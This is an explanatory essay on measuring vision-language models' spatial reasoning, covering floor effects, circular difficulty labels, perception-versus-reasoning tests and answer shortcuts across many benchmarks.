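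The decline would appear even if all the items were equally difficult. If each person had an 80 percent chance of solving any item, about 33 percent of the items (0.8⁵) would be solved by all five people, and just under 1 percent by at most one. The rule would label these groups easy and hard, even though they differed only by chance. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for scientists, calls this circular analysis, in which researchers sort their data by an outcome and then treat a difference in that outcome as a finding. Sinha and colleagues could have avoided it by sorting the items with one group's answers and measuring accuracy with another's, or by sorting them by a setting of the generator, such as the angle of rotation.

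The reported human accuracies don't follow the rule exactly. They are 85 to 95 percent on easy items, where the rule requires 100, and 10 to 25 percent on hard items, where it allows at most 20. Perhaps some came from people whose answers didn't determine the labels, in which case part of the decline is a real finding. But Sinha and colleagues present the accuracies as consistent with the rule. One figure caption also puts human accuracy above 80 percent at every difficulty level, which contradicts both the rule and the text.

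The sizes of the three groups cause a further problem. The paper lists 32 percent of items as easy, 45 percent as medium and 23 percent as hard. The highest human average that the rule allows is

0.32 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2 ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent, which is below the reported average of about 80. If we use the reported accuracies for each level instead, the average is at most 65 percent.

The human score of 80 percent may come from an easier subset, since the paper's main text describes a pool of only 20 items per task for the human study. In that case, a fair comparison would use the models' scores on the same 160 items. If people scored 65 percent on the full benchmark, for example, their lead over Gemini would still be large, but about 32 points instead of 48.

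The hard items, about 184 of the 800, also need checking. By definition, people answered these items correctly at most 20 percent of the time, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Very tempting wrong options could cause this, but so could unclear pictures or errors in the answer key.

A floor effect is a simpler explanation for the models' flat line than a missing operation. It occurs when scores are so close to chance that they can't separate easy items from hard ones, or one model from another. A model that guesses on everything scores 25 percent on easy, medium and hard items alike, so the flat line adds little to what the low average already shows.

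A floor effect can also hide a weak ability. Item response theory, a branch of psychological measurement, describes the probability of a right answer in terms of the solver's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. A simple version with a guessing level c is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(b − θ))

Suppose an easy item has difficulty b = 3 and a hard one has b = 5. A strong solver with ability θ = 4 has an 80 percent chance of answering the easy item correctly and a 45 percent chance on the hard one. For a weak solver with θ = 0, the chances are 28.6 and 25.5 percent. The solvers differ only in their degree of the same ability, but the weak solver's results barely vary with difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this theory to language models to choose test items, because an item whose difficulty is far from a model's ability provides little information about that ability.

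Researchers need easier items to find out whether models lack an operation. If a model still scored at chance on paper folding with a large, clear picture and one fold instead of the two in Mind's Eye, there would be a stronger case that it lacks the operation. Difficulty does affect scores that are above chance, as Yuan and colleagues' paper folding results for GPT-5.5 show.

Another approach is to compare results on related items. In Spatial-IQ, Rim and colleagues checked whether solvers who succeeded on a stack of objects at 90 degrees also tended to succeed on the same stack at 180. The correlation was 0.39 for people and about 0.17 to 0.23 for the leading models, though only 0.07 for Kimi. Independent guesses would give a correlation of about zero, so the leading models' successes were probably not all luck. However, some stacks may have been easier than others at both angles.

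### What the wrong answers reveal

Each item had three wrong options, one of which Sinha and colleagues had designed around a particular confusion. They tested whether wrong answers favoured this distractor, which should attract a third of the errors if the choice among wrong options is random. Models' errors were consistent with random choice on both Mental Transformation (p = 0.44) and Paper Folding (p = 0.52). They also did not reliably favour the designed distractor on any single item, after correction for the number of items tested. People's errors did favour it on Paper Folding (p = 0.014), with weaker evidence of the same pattern on Mental Transformation (p = 0.073).

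This result is evidence against one defence of the models, that they can rotate objects but mistake mirror images for rotations. It also makes the distractors much less useful for diagnosis, because a researcher can't infer from evenly spread errors that a model confused reflection with rotation or failed to undo a fold. People's errors on Paper Folding are more informative because they suggest that some people worked through part of the problem before making a mistake.

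The tests do not rule out a moderate preference for the distractor, however. Sinha and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for several answers to the same item. Its estimates and standard errors imply that the distractor's true share of errors could be from about 26 to 50 percent on Mental Transformation, and from 28 to 43 percent on Paper Folding. Combining results across language models may also hide differences between them. InternVL3.5 chose the distractor in 45 percent of its errors on Mental Transformation, compared with 27 percent for LLaVA.

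Errors on other spatial tests have shown clearer patterns. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about realistic scenes, sorts models' failures into a few recurring types, such as misplacing objects or confusing which object is in front. But people identified these types by reading the replies, and a reader can find a plausible explanation for an error even when the model's final answer was a guess.

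### Experiments on a model that is nearly guessing

A floor effect also limits what researchers can learn by changing one condition and comparing scores. Sinha and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the same items at two image resolutions and found no significant difference. They concluded that image quality wasn't limiting the models' performance. But this model was close to chance on nearly every task even at the higher resolution, so its score could not have fallen much at the lower one.

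They also switched off individual attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words and regions of the image. Accuracy barely changed, and they suggested that the model had no specific circuit for the task. The same objection applies, because a model that is already guessing will score about the same with heads switched off. Mental Composition allows a better test than the others because the model scored 36.4 percent on it, but that is still only about 11 points above chance.

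In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured the model's attention to each answer option on 200 items. When the model answered correctly, the correct option received more attention than the distractors (0.24 against 0.16). When it answered incorrectly, the option it chose and the correct one received about the same attention (0.18 and 0.17). They concluded that models attend to the right places but can't reason about what is there.

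The numbers don't support this very well. On the items the model got wrong, it showed no sign of having located the right option. The results are also inconsistent. The model answered 87 of the 200 items correctly, or 43.5 percent, but its reported accuracy was only 35.7 percent on the quarter of items with the most attention to the correct option. If more attention went with more right answers, as Sinha and colleagues report, we would expect accuracy on that quarter to be above 43.5 percent. The 43.5 percent is also surprising, because no open model averaged more than 29 percent on the full benchmark.

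### Can better prompts help?

Sinha and colleagues compared their standard prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning in a fixed sequence, with four alternatives. One adds a hint, and another, called a meta-task prompt, explains what kind of puzzle the item is. They report that structured prompts raised scores on Abstraction by about 1.3 points and hints lowered scores on Transformation by about 0.9. They conclude that prompting helps models derive rules but not manipulate shapes.

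On a 100-item task, one point is one item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two results question by question instead of comparing only the totals. If a new prompt gains g items and loses l out of n, the standard error of the difference is

√((g + l) − (g − l)²/n)/n

as *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) sets out. With 11 items gained and 10 lost, the improvement is 1 point, the standard error is 4.6 points and the 95 percent interval runs from −8 to +10.

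Averages over several models and tasks are more precise, but not precise enough to make a one-point effect convincing. If six models guessed independently on three such tasks, the average difference between two prompts would have a standard error of 1.4 points.

The detailed scores don't show the reported pattern either. Sinha and colleagues list results under all the prompts for six open models. The averages for the Transformation tasks are:

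| Task | Standard prompt | Hint | Meta-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Transformation | 30.2% | 34.8% | 32.7% |
| Paper Folding | 27.4% | 25.3% | 27.2% |
| Mental Composition | 28.4% | 27.5% | 30.5% |

Hints raised all six models' scores on Mental Transformation. The meta-task prompt raised the average Transformation score by 1.5 points and the average Abstraction score by 1.4. The published effects may come from a different set of models, but these figures give no reason to think that prompts affect the two kinds of task differently.

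The paper's baselines differ by more than most of these effects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 25.7 percent on Mental Transformation in the main results, 34 percent in the distractor analysis and 35 percent in a separate experiment on improving prompts. In that experiment, rewritten prompts raised the model's scores by 6 to 8 points on four tasks. Sinha and colleagues call these gains modest and take them as evidence that the problem lies in the model. They may be right, since the improved scores were no higher than 42 percent, but gains of this size are large for a model so close to chance.

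A more structured prompt can sometimes raise a near-chance score. *Ψ-0.6* (2026) reports that its model scored near chance on questions about a turning camera when asked directly, but improved with such a prompt. A version fine-tuned on similar questions stayed near chance, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety in the training scenes.

### The case for the paper's conclusion

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they used only multiple-choice questions and flat drawings, that their human participants were not experts, and that their tasks stand in for a wider range of abilities. They also say they can't rule out every shortcut, and they warn against treating a score as evidence of how a model computes its answer. By that standard, the scores alone don't justify the claim that models lack foundational operations.

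There is good evidence for the more modest conclusion that these models were much worse than people at these tasks. Even with the lower estimate of the human average, the gap is about 32 points, far more than sampling error could produce. The weakness appears across 18 models from many developers, and the distractor tests show that mirror images alone do not explain it.

Studies of newer models have also found large gaps between models and people. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) tested GPT-5 on eight spatial benchmarks. GPT-5 did well at estimating sizes and judging how objects in a single view are related, but often trailed people by more than 30 points on other abilities, such as imagining a scene from another viewpoint. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50 percent on a SpatialViz-Bench task where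 people score about 79 percent.

The widest gap between models and people comes from *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose 85 items require looking closely at a picture again and again, for example to count tangled loops. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. Answers had to match exactly, so guessing would rarely have helped. These items test visual search more than rotation or folding. GPT-5.5 scored much better on paper folding, which shows that a model can be fairly good at folding and still very weak at visual search.

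## Is a wrong answer a failure to see or a failure to reason?

To solve a paper folding item, the solver has to read from the drawings which way the sheet folds and where the hole is, and then work out where the hole's reflections fall. Someone who misreads the hole's position but reflects it perfectly gets the item wrong, and receives the same score as someone who reads the position correctly but reflects it across the wrong line.

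Suppose a solver reads everything it needs from the picture with probability p, and then reasons correctly with probability r. Leaving out lucky guesses, its expected score is

s = p × r

A model could score 36 percent by reading the picture correctly 90 percent of the time and then reasoning correctly 40 percent of the time, or with those two rates swapped. A clearer picture would raise the first model's score only slightly, but could more than double the second's.

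Small errors in reading pictures also add up. A solver that reads each picture in a Bongard problem correctly 95 percent of the time reads all twelve correctly only 54 percent of the time.

### Describing each picture first

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate failures to see from failures to reason. They used GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, on three sets of puzzles: Mini-ARC, BONGARD-LOGO and ACRE. Mini-ARC has small ARC-style grids, which the models saw as images. In ACRE, six examples show some objects and a board that is either lit or unlit. The solver then has to say that a new group of objects would light the board, that it would not, or that the examples are not enough to tell.

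The experiment had two stages:

1. The model receives one image, without the rest of the puzzle, and describes it in words. The prompt tells it to pay attention to features that people notice easily, such as objects, colours and shapes.
2. The model receives the whole puzzle, with each image's description added, and answers it.

Describing each image separately matters because the rule lies in what the images have in common, which a description based on one image can't mention. Wang and colleagues compared the results with the same model's answers when it was given only the images.

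| Puzzles | Model | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| BONGARD-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The gains are similar in size but not equally convincing. The BONGARD-LOGO scores seem to come from 100 puzzles, so luck could account for much of an 11-point difference. On ACRE, if each question is scored separately, guessing among three answers would give about 33 percent, so LLaVA-1.5 may only have risen from below chance to chance.

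A further test on ACRE is the best evidence in the paper. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the score was 82.5 percent, not far below the 93 percent GPT-4o achieved alone. Better descriptions raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 48 points. But ACRE's objects are easy to name, and little reasoning remains once they are listed in words. Wang and colleagues ran this test only on ACRE, so it doesn't show that LLaVA-1.5 could find the rules in Mini-ARC given good descriptions.

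### Are 80 percent of the errors perceptual?

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 200 puzzles. They divided each solution into four steps: reading the examples, finding the rule, reading the test input and applying the rule. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and concluded that about 80 percent of failures were perceptual. Their counts for the three sets add up as follows:

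| Outcome | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 104 |
| Error in reading a picture | 103 | 62 |
| Error in reasoning | 17 | 34 |

Perceptual errors make up 86 percent of the failures with images only and 65 percent with descriptions. The earliest-step rule inflates both figures, because when a model misreads a grid and would also have missed the pattern in it, the failure is counted only as perceptual. The table shows signs of this, since with descriptions there were 41 fewer perceptual errors but only 24 more correct answers, and the number of reasoning errors doubled.

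The Mini-ARC sample allows a rough estimate of p and r. With images only, GPT-4o read 11 of 50 puzzles without perceptual errors and solved six of those, so p is 22 percent and r is 55 percent. If these rates are typical, perfect reading would raise its score from 12 to 55 percent, while perfect reasoning would raise it only to 22 percent. Misreading was therefore the larger obstacle, but GPT-4o still failed about half of the puzzles it read correctly. The rate was about the same with descriptions, where it solved 13 of the 26 puzzles it read correctly.

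One objection to the experiment is that describing a picture is already a form of abstraction. The heart in the puzzle about convex shapes might be described as "a heart" or as "a closed outline with a dent at the top". The second description picks out the feature that matters for solving the puzzle, even if its writer never saw the other pictures. Describing each picture in isolation prevents comparisons between images, but the writer still has to choose which features to mention, and that choice is arguably part of finding the rule.

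The descriptions also give a model more text to build on. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains solely to better perception, but they didn't test whether the same amount of other text would have helped. This objection doesn't apply to the 48-point gain on ACRE, since LLaVA-1.5 had descriptions in both conditions.

The findings also don't apply to most published ARC scores, which come from models given the grids as text. For this reason, researchers have compared text and image versions of ConceptARC.

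### When a model's description is wrong but its answer is right

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested newer models with a different method. It has 1,391 puzzles like those in intelligence tests, some with abstract figures and some with realistic pictures. For each of 209 realistic puzzles, people checked and corrected a written description that covers everything relevant without giving away the rule or the answer. The model had to describe the puzzle as if to someone who couldn't see it, then reason and answer, all in one response. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compared each description with the checked one, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 93 percent of the time.

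The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

| Model | All items right | Right after a correct description | Right after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 26.8% | 13 of 25 | 43 of 184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 90 of 130 | 18 of 79 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 175 of 193 | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 90.9% | 163 of 179 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 88.0% | 156 of 177 | 28 of 32 |

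Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasize that the three strongest models got 9 to 12 percent of items wrong after a correct description, so an accurate description doesn't guarantee a correct answer. More surprisingly, the last column shows that the two 2026 models did about as well after a faulty description as after a correct one, whereas GPT-4o almost always failed after a faulty description.

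These models can reason at length before they write anything visible, so the description may be an incomplete report written after solving the puzzle rather than a step toward the answer. For this reason, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a faulty description isn't a reliable sign of a failure to see. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the human annotators on only about 13 of Claude's 209 descriptions, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

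The share of wrong answers that followed a faulty description also varies by model. It was 92 percent for LLaVA-1.6, 60 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 44 percent for GPT-4o and 16 percent for each of the 2026 models. The 80 percent that Wang and colleagues found therefore applies to two older models on particular puzzles, not to abstraction tests in general.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then gave three of the models the checked descriptions along with the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on completing sequences rose from 38.3 to 66.7 percent, which suggests that misreading the pictures had caused many of its errors. Its score on picking the odd one out rose only from 52.9 to 56.9 percent. GPT-4o gained 2 to 6 points, depending on the type of puzzle, and still got about 10 to 17 percent of the items wrong. Misreading the pictures probably didn't cause those remaining errors, though a model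 can also overlook something in a text.

### Spatial items are harder to put into words

The 209 items include no rotation puzzles, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues couldn't describe them without losing information or giving away the transformation. Scores on the full benchmark give only indirect evidence about rotation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8 percent on rotation puzzles with abstract figures but 35.1 percent on those with realistic pictures. The model can evidently solve some rotation puzzles, so a general inability to rotate doesn't explain the lower score. Misreading the realistic pictures might explain it, but the two sets match only by category, so the realistic puzzles may also require harder rotations.

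The evidence that misreading isn't the whole problem is clearer for paper folding, since o3 got only 25 percent of the patterns right even in the text version of MentalBlackboard.

*11PLUS-BENCH* (2025) looks for both causes of error, perception and reasoning, in the features of test items. Its 915 items come from spatial aptitude tests for children aged about 11 and over. For each item, experts counted the visual components in the question and its options, and the reasoning steps needed. The researchers then checked which of these features predicted a wrong answer.

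For the three people who took the test, the complexity of the patterns best predicted errors, while the number of certain reasoning steps best predicted how long they took. This suggests that people make mistakes mainly when a figure is hard to take in, and that additional reasoning mostly slows them down. But the predictions were weak, scoring between 0.58 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

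For most of the 14 models, the same features didn't predict errors reliably. *11PLUS-BENCH* takes this as a sign that models don't reason about space in a structured way. A floor effect could produce the same result, because if a model is guessing, an item's features can't predict whether it will answer correctly. For some models, image resolution was among the more influential features, which would point to trouble reading the image, but this finding is also unreliable if those models were mostly guessing.

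A simpler comparison in the study is more informative. The models received each item either as a single image containing the question and all the options, or as separate images. OpenAI's GPT models scored 4 points lower on average with the single image. Since the puzzles were the same, some errors must have come from the layout. SPACE and Mind the Gap also use single images, so their scores may be slightly too low for the same reason, though adding 4 points would leave most of the gap with human scores.

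### Tests of basic visual skills

Another approach is to use items that need hardly any reasoning. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 such items in 22 types, based on textbooks and visual tests for children under 12. Some ask the solver to follow a line through a tangle, find two identical figures or count blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent.

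| Type of item | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% |
| Find the same figure | 80.0% | 14.7% |
| Count 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% |
| Paper folding | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| Rotation patterns | 100% | 55.0% |
| Logic patterns | 100% | 67.9% |

Gemini did best on logic patterns and worst on finding identical figures, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning were its main difficulty. There are only about 18 items of each type on average, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large.

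Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the items to groups of children. Gemini scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 points lower than typical six-year-olds. This comparison rests on a very short test and on children from a single school population.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.3 percent on 500 items, while GPT-5 (2025) scored 67.3 percent. GPT-5's weakest area was visual tracking, at 48 percent. The skill names need some caution, because each of the ten tasks counts towards two skills, and one task includes a visual form of sudoku. A score for "visual memory" or "visual discrimination" therefore partly reflects reasoning.

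Some errors on KidVis are not clearly failures to see or failures to reason. When shown a cat with five legs, for example, models tended to answer that it had four. They may have missed the extra leg, or their knowledge of cats may have overridden what they saw.

### What larger images reveal

Scores on BabyVision rose quickly during 2026. The Hugging Face page for Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, lists 85.7 percent for that model and between 81.2 and 90.5 percent for four others. These models could use Python to crop, enlarge and measure an image. BabyVision also has a version in which models answer by drawing on the picture.

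*ResVision* (2026), a paper from December, reports scores obtained without such tools and describes a simple test of whether models had misread the pictures. The researchers resized each image according to how much fine detail it contained, usually making it larger, and asked the same questions again. Enlarging an image adds no information, because software calculates the new pixels from the old ones.

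| Model | Original size | Resized |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | about 55% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 57.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 50.6% |

Resizing the pictures was enough to raise these models' scores by 10 to 24 points. The questions and the reasoning they required stayed the same, so the gains are strong evidence that the models had misread many of the pictures.

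In one of the paper's examples, a shoe in a photograph has four white stripes but is only 63 pixels wide, so just two of the image vectors that the language model receives cover its width. The model counted three stripes. After a fourfold enlargement, eight vectors covered its width, and the model counted four. A well-known brand of shoe has three stripes, so the model may have filled in from memory what it couldn't make out.

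Reasoning also affects scores on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills. With the ability to zoom in on parts of the image, Kimi K3 scored 58.1 percent at low reasoning effort and 80.8 percent at maximum effort. Some of this gain may come from more frequent zooming, but the test clearly doesn't measure vision alone.

### Where does the information get lost?

A failure to see can occur in the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors and may lose a detail, or in the language model, which may not use a detail that the vectors contain. Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal numbers.

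Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, probed four families of vision encoder: CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and an older type called ViT. They made 20,000 pairs of images for each of several tasks, including one with block figures like those of Shepard and Metzler. Half of the pairs showed the same object from two directions, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image. For every layer of each encoder, they averaged the vectors for each image's patches and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

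The probes did best on the middle layers. When the two views of a block figure differed only by a turn around the vertical axis, probes did better than guessing on at least one layer of every encoder. In most encoders this signal faded towards the final layers, though DINOv3 kept more of it. When the viewing height also changed, only the largest version of DINOv3 had a usable signal, and only around layers 18 and 19.

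Many multimodal models give the language model only the output of a layer at or near the end of the encoder. If the information needed to distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image has faded by that layer, the model will fail a rotation item however well it reasons. For rotations that also change the viewing height, most of the encoders never seem to hold this information in a form these probes could detect, so using an earlier layer wouldn't help.

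The paper's title claims more than this method can show. The probe is a classifier trained on thousands of labelled pairs, so it and the encoder solved the task together. Mason and colleagues also tested the encoders outside multimodal models. A language model receives separate vectors for different parts of the image rather than one average, and these may preserve details that averaging removes.

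A counting experiment in *ResVision* suggests that information can also get lost after encoding. The encoder turned a strip containing between 6 and 20 small shapes into ten vectors, and a probe read the correct number from these vectors every time. The language model was right at least 93 percent of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 27 percent of the time with exactly ten, and never with more than ten. The vectors contained enough information to tell the pictures apart, but with ten or more shapes the language model usually didn't turn it into a correct count. However, if more shapes meant more ink, the probe may have had the easier task of estimating the total ink rather than counting.

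### Controls that separate the two failures

A benchmark can test reading and reasoning separately on the same item. For paper folding, designers could ask the model which way the sheet folds and where the hole is. In a separate conversation, they could give it a checked description of the folds and the hole, without the picture, and ask for the unfolded pattern. The two results help to explain a wrong answer to the original item:

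| Reads the picture correctly | Solves it from the description | Likely cause of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Misreading |
| Yes | No | Faulty folding |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Difficulty doing both together, or a random slip |

Unlike the earliest-step rule, this method can identify a reasoning failure even when the model also makes a perceptual one. It also doesn't rely on the model's account of how it reached its answer, which matters for models that reason before they write. Designers would need to repeat each question several times, because a model that is right half the time could be placed in any row by chance.

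An even simpler test is to show the picture at several sizes and the options as separate images. If the score rises, misreading caused at least some of the errors. If it doesn't, the model may still be misreading the picture in ways these changes don't fix.

When words can't convey a figure, designers can instead remove the need to transform it mentally. Li and colleagues did this in PureSpace by giving models a drawing of the result, so that the models only had to match it to an option. Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the Components of Geometric Understanding in Vision Language Models*, used puzzles in which five of six figures share a geometric property, such as having a point at the exact middle of a line. The original puzzles show the figures at different angles, and the new versions remove the need for rotation by giving them all the same orientation. Fifteen American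 adults did about equally well on both. Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) did nearly as well as the adults when every figure was at 90 degrees, worse at other shared angles, and worst when the angles were mixed. It could therefore often recognize the property, and a low score on the original puzzles alone would have understated its grasp of geometry.

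## Can a model answer correctly without the ability being tested?

A correct answer can be misleading because the model may have used a shortcut, which is a way to get the answer without the ability being tested. For example, it may pick C because the right option is always C. Most shortcuts are harder to spot than this, and a check that exposes one kind often misses the others.

### Choosing from the options alone

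RAVEN is a set of computer-made matrix puzzles from 2019, with eight answer options each. Its generator made every wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer. A made-up set of four options shows the problem:

| Option | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Triangle | Small | Black |
| B | Triangle | Large | White |
| C | Triangle | Large | Black |
| D | Square | Large | Black |

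Three of the options are triangles, three are large and three are black. Only C has all three majority features, so it must be the answer, whatever the matrix looks like.

Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained networks on only the answer options from RAVEN, without the rest of each puzzle. One network chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. A high score on RAVEN is therefore weak evidence that a trained network has found any rules.

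Hu and colleagues repaired the puzzles in a new version, I-RAVEN. Its program starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one feature changed. It then copies both options, changing a second feature, and a third round brings the total to eight. If the right answer is a large black triangle, two rounds that change colour and shape give a large black triangle, a large white triangle, a large black square and a large white square. Each colour and each shape appears twice, so choosing the most common features doesn't reveal the answer. Networks trained only on these options scored about as well as guessing.

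Other evidence suggests that success on RAVEN can be shallow. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) describe an earlier test that presented the same concepts in varied forms to programs that had beaten people on RAVEN. The results suggested that the programs had not learned concepts that generalize.

The check for this shortcut is to hide the question and show only the options. The hard items in PureSpace need the same check.

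### Counting instead of folding

In the paper folding items of SpatialViz-Bench, Wang and colleagues make the wrong options by mirroring, moving, adding or deleting holes. Adding or deleting a hole changes the total, so counting can rule out some options, as it can in Mind the Gap. If two of an item's four options have the wrong number of holes, a solver who only counts will score 50 percent on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 43 percent on this task, the best of any model, could come partly from counting.

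The open-ended answers that Yilmaz and colleagues collected show that counting the holes is easier for models than placing them. When o3 received the folds as images, it gave the right number of holes on 51 percent of items, too many on 30 percent and too few on 19 percent. It got the whole pattern right on only 10 percent, though that score also counts the direction each hole points. The text version leaves direction out, and o3 still got the number right much more often than the whole pattern (44 percent against 25). If every wrong option in a multiple-choice test had the wrong number of holes, o3 would appear much better at folding than it is.

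Asking about one pattern at a time, as in VisFactor, prevents a solver from comparing options but not from rejecting a pattern because it has the wrong number of holes. Giving every wrong option the right number of holes is a more direct remedy. Designers can also write a program that only counts holes, run it on the test and publish its score beside the chance level.

Tasks with solids have similar weaknesses. A net of one square and four triangles folds into a pyramid, so a solver who counts the faces can rule out a cube or a prism without folding anything. In SpatialViz-Bench's Cube Assembly task, the program makes wrong options by adding cubes to the correct part or removing cubes from it. If the full stack has 12 cubes and the part shown has 7, the missing part must have 5, so a solver can reject any option with 4 or 6 by counting.

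The cube-net questions in SpatialViz-Bench are better protected against shortcuts. Their wrong options swap the colours of two faces or rotate the pattern on a face, so every option has the same faces and counting them doesn't help. A solver can still eliminate some of the colour swaps by working out which faces end up opposite each other, but this doesn't eliminate options with a rotated pattern.

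### Answering without the picture

An image-free baseline is the score a model gets when testers remove the picture or blank it out. If the score stays well above chance, the model must be using clues in the wording of the questions or the pattern of correct answers.

On SpatialViz-Bench, a language model that received only the text scored 25.9 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for random answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the images are indispensable. It is fair to conclude that the text alone is not enough, but the result doesn't rule out the shortcuts above. The options in most items are pictures, so removing the images also removes the holes that a solver might count. A text-only model would also score near chance on RAVEN.

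A model can also answer correctly without the images by luck. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, a model tried 522 tasks three times each without the images. It passed 67 of them at least once but only 4 all three times. If 77 of the tasks were coin flips and the rest were impossible to guess, the model would pass about 67 at least once and about 10 all three times, so the result looks like guessing. One question asks whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. The model answered correctly on its first attempt and changed its answer on the next two. Another question asks what created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and the wording alone suggests a flash flood.

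*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models without images and found that many of the scores that held up came from a model giving the same answer every time, when that answer happened to be a common one. Comparing such a score with the score for always choosing the most common answer would reveal this, but comparing it with random guessing would not.

Models can answer many questions on some widely used benchmarks without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six general and medical benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy. They also often described the missing images in detail, so a convincing description of a picture doesn't prove that a model has seen it.

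These percentages can mislead because they don't subtract what guessing would achieve. A model that scores 45 percent on a four-option folding test with the pictures and 25 percent without them has "kept" 56 percent of its accuracy, even though guessing alone would score 25 percent. The result also doesn't show that folding or rotation items have the same problem, because none of the six benchmarks consists of spatial puzzles, and medical questions often contain clues such as a patient's symptoms.

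When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did much worse than when they left the image out without saying so. Baselines in which the model is told the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much it can get from the text.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, apply the idea to individual answers. They count an answer as visual only if the model is right with the real picture and wrong with a black one. This rule removes questions that a model can reliably answer without the picture, but guessing still affects the score. With four options, a model that guesses both times satisfies the rule on about 19 percent of items (0.25 × 0.75). A model that always reads the picture correctly, and guesses when it is black, satisfies it on only 75 percent. Scores should therefore be compared with 19 and 75 percent,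 instead of 0 and 100.

### Learning the habits of a generator

An image-free baseline measures what a model can already answer without the images, but Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that it doesn't measure what a model could learn to answer that way. Some answers in the benchmarks they studied follow patterns that a model could learn. In VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, which asks about photographs, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the nearer object in the 42 that mention one.

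To measure patterns that a test's questions share, Brown and colleagues divide the test into five parts. They train a text-only language model on the questions and answers from four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on each part once. The model sees no images and hasn't seen the answers to the questions it is tested on, so any gain from training comes from the shared patterns.

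| Benchmark | Text-only model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar and on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so an ordinary blind test would not have revealed a problem with either benchmark. After training, its scores on the two were almost 10 points apart. By contrast, training on MMMU, a test of college subjects, didn't help, but GPT-4o could answer 52.3 percent of the MMMU multiple-choice questions without the images, mostly from what it already knew.

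Developers can give a model the same advantage without using the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Anyone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the model had improved at spatial reasoning.

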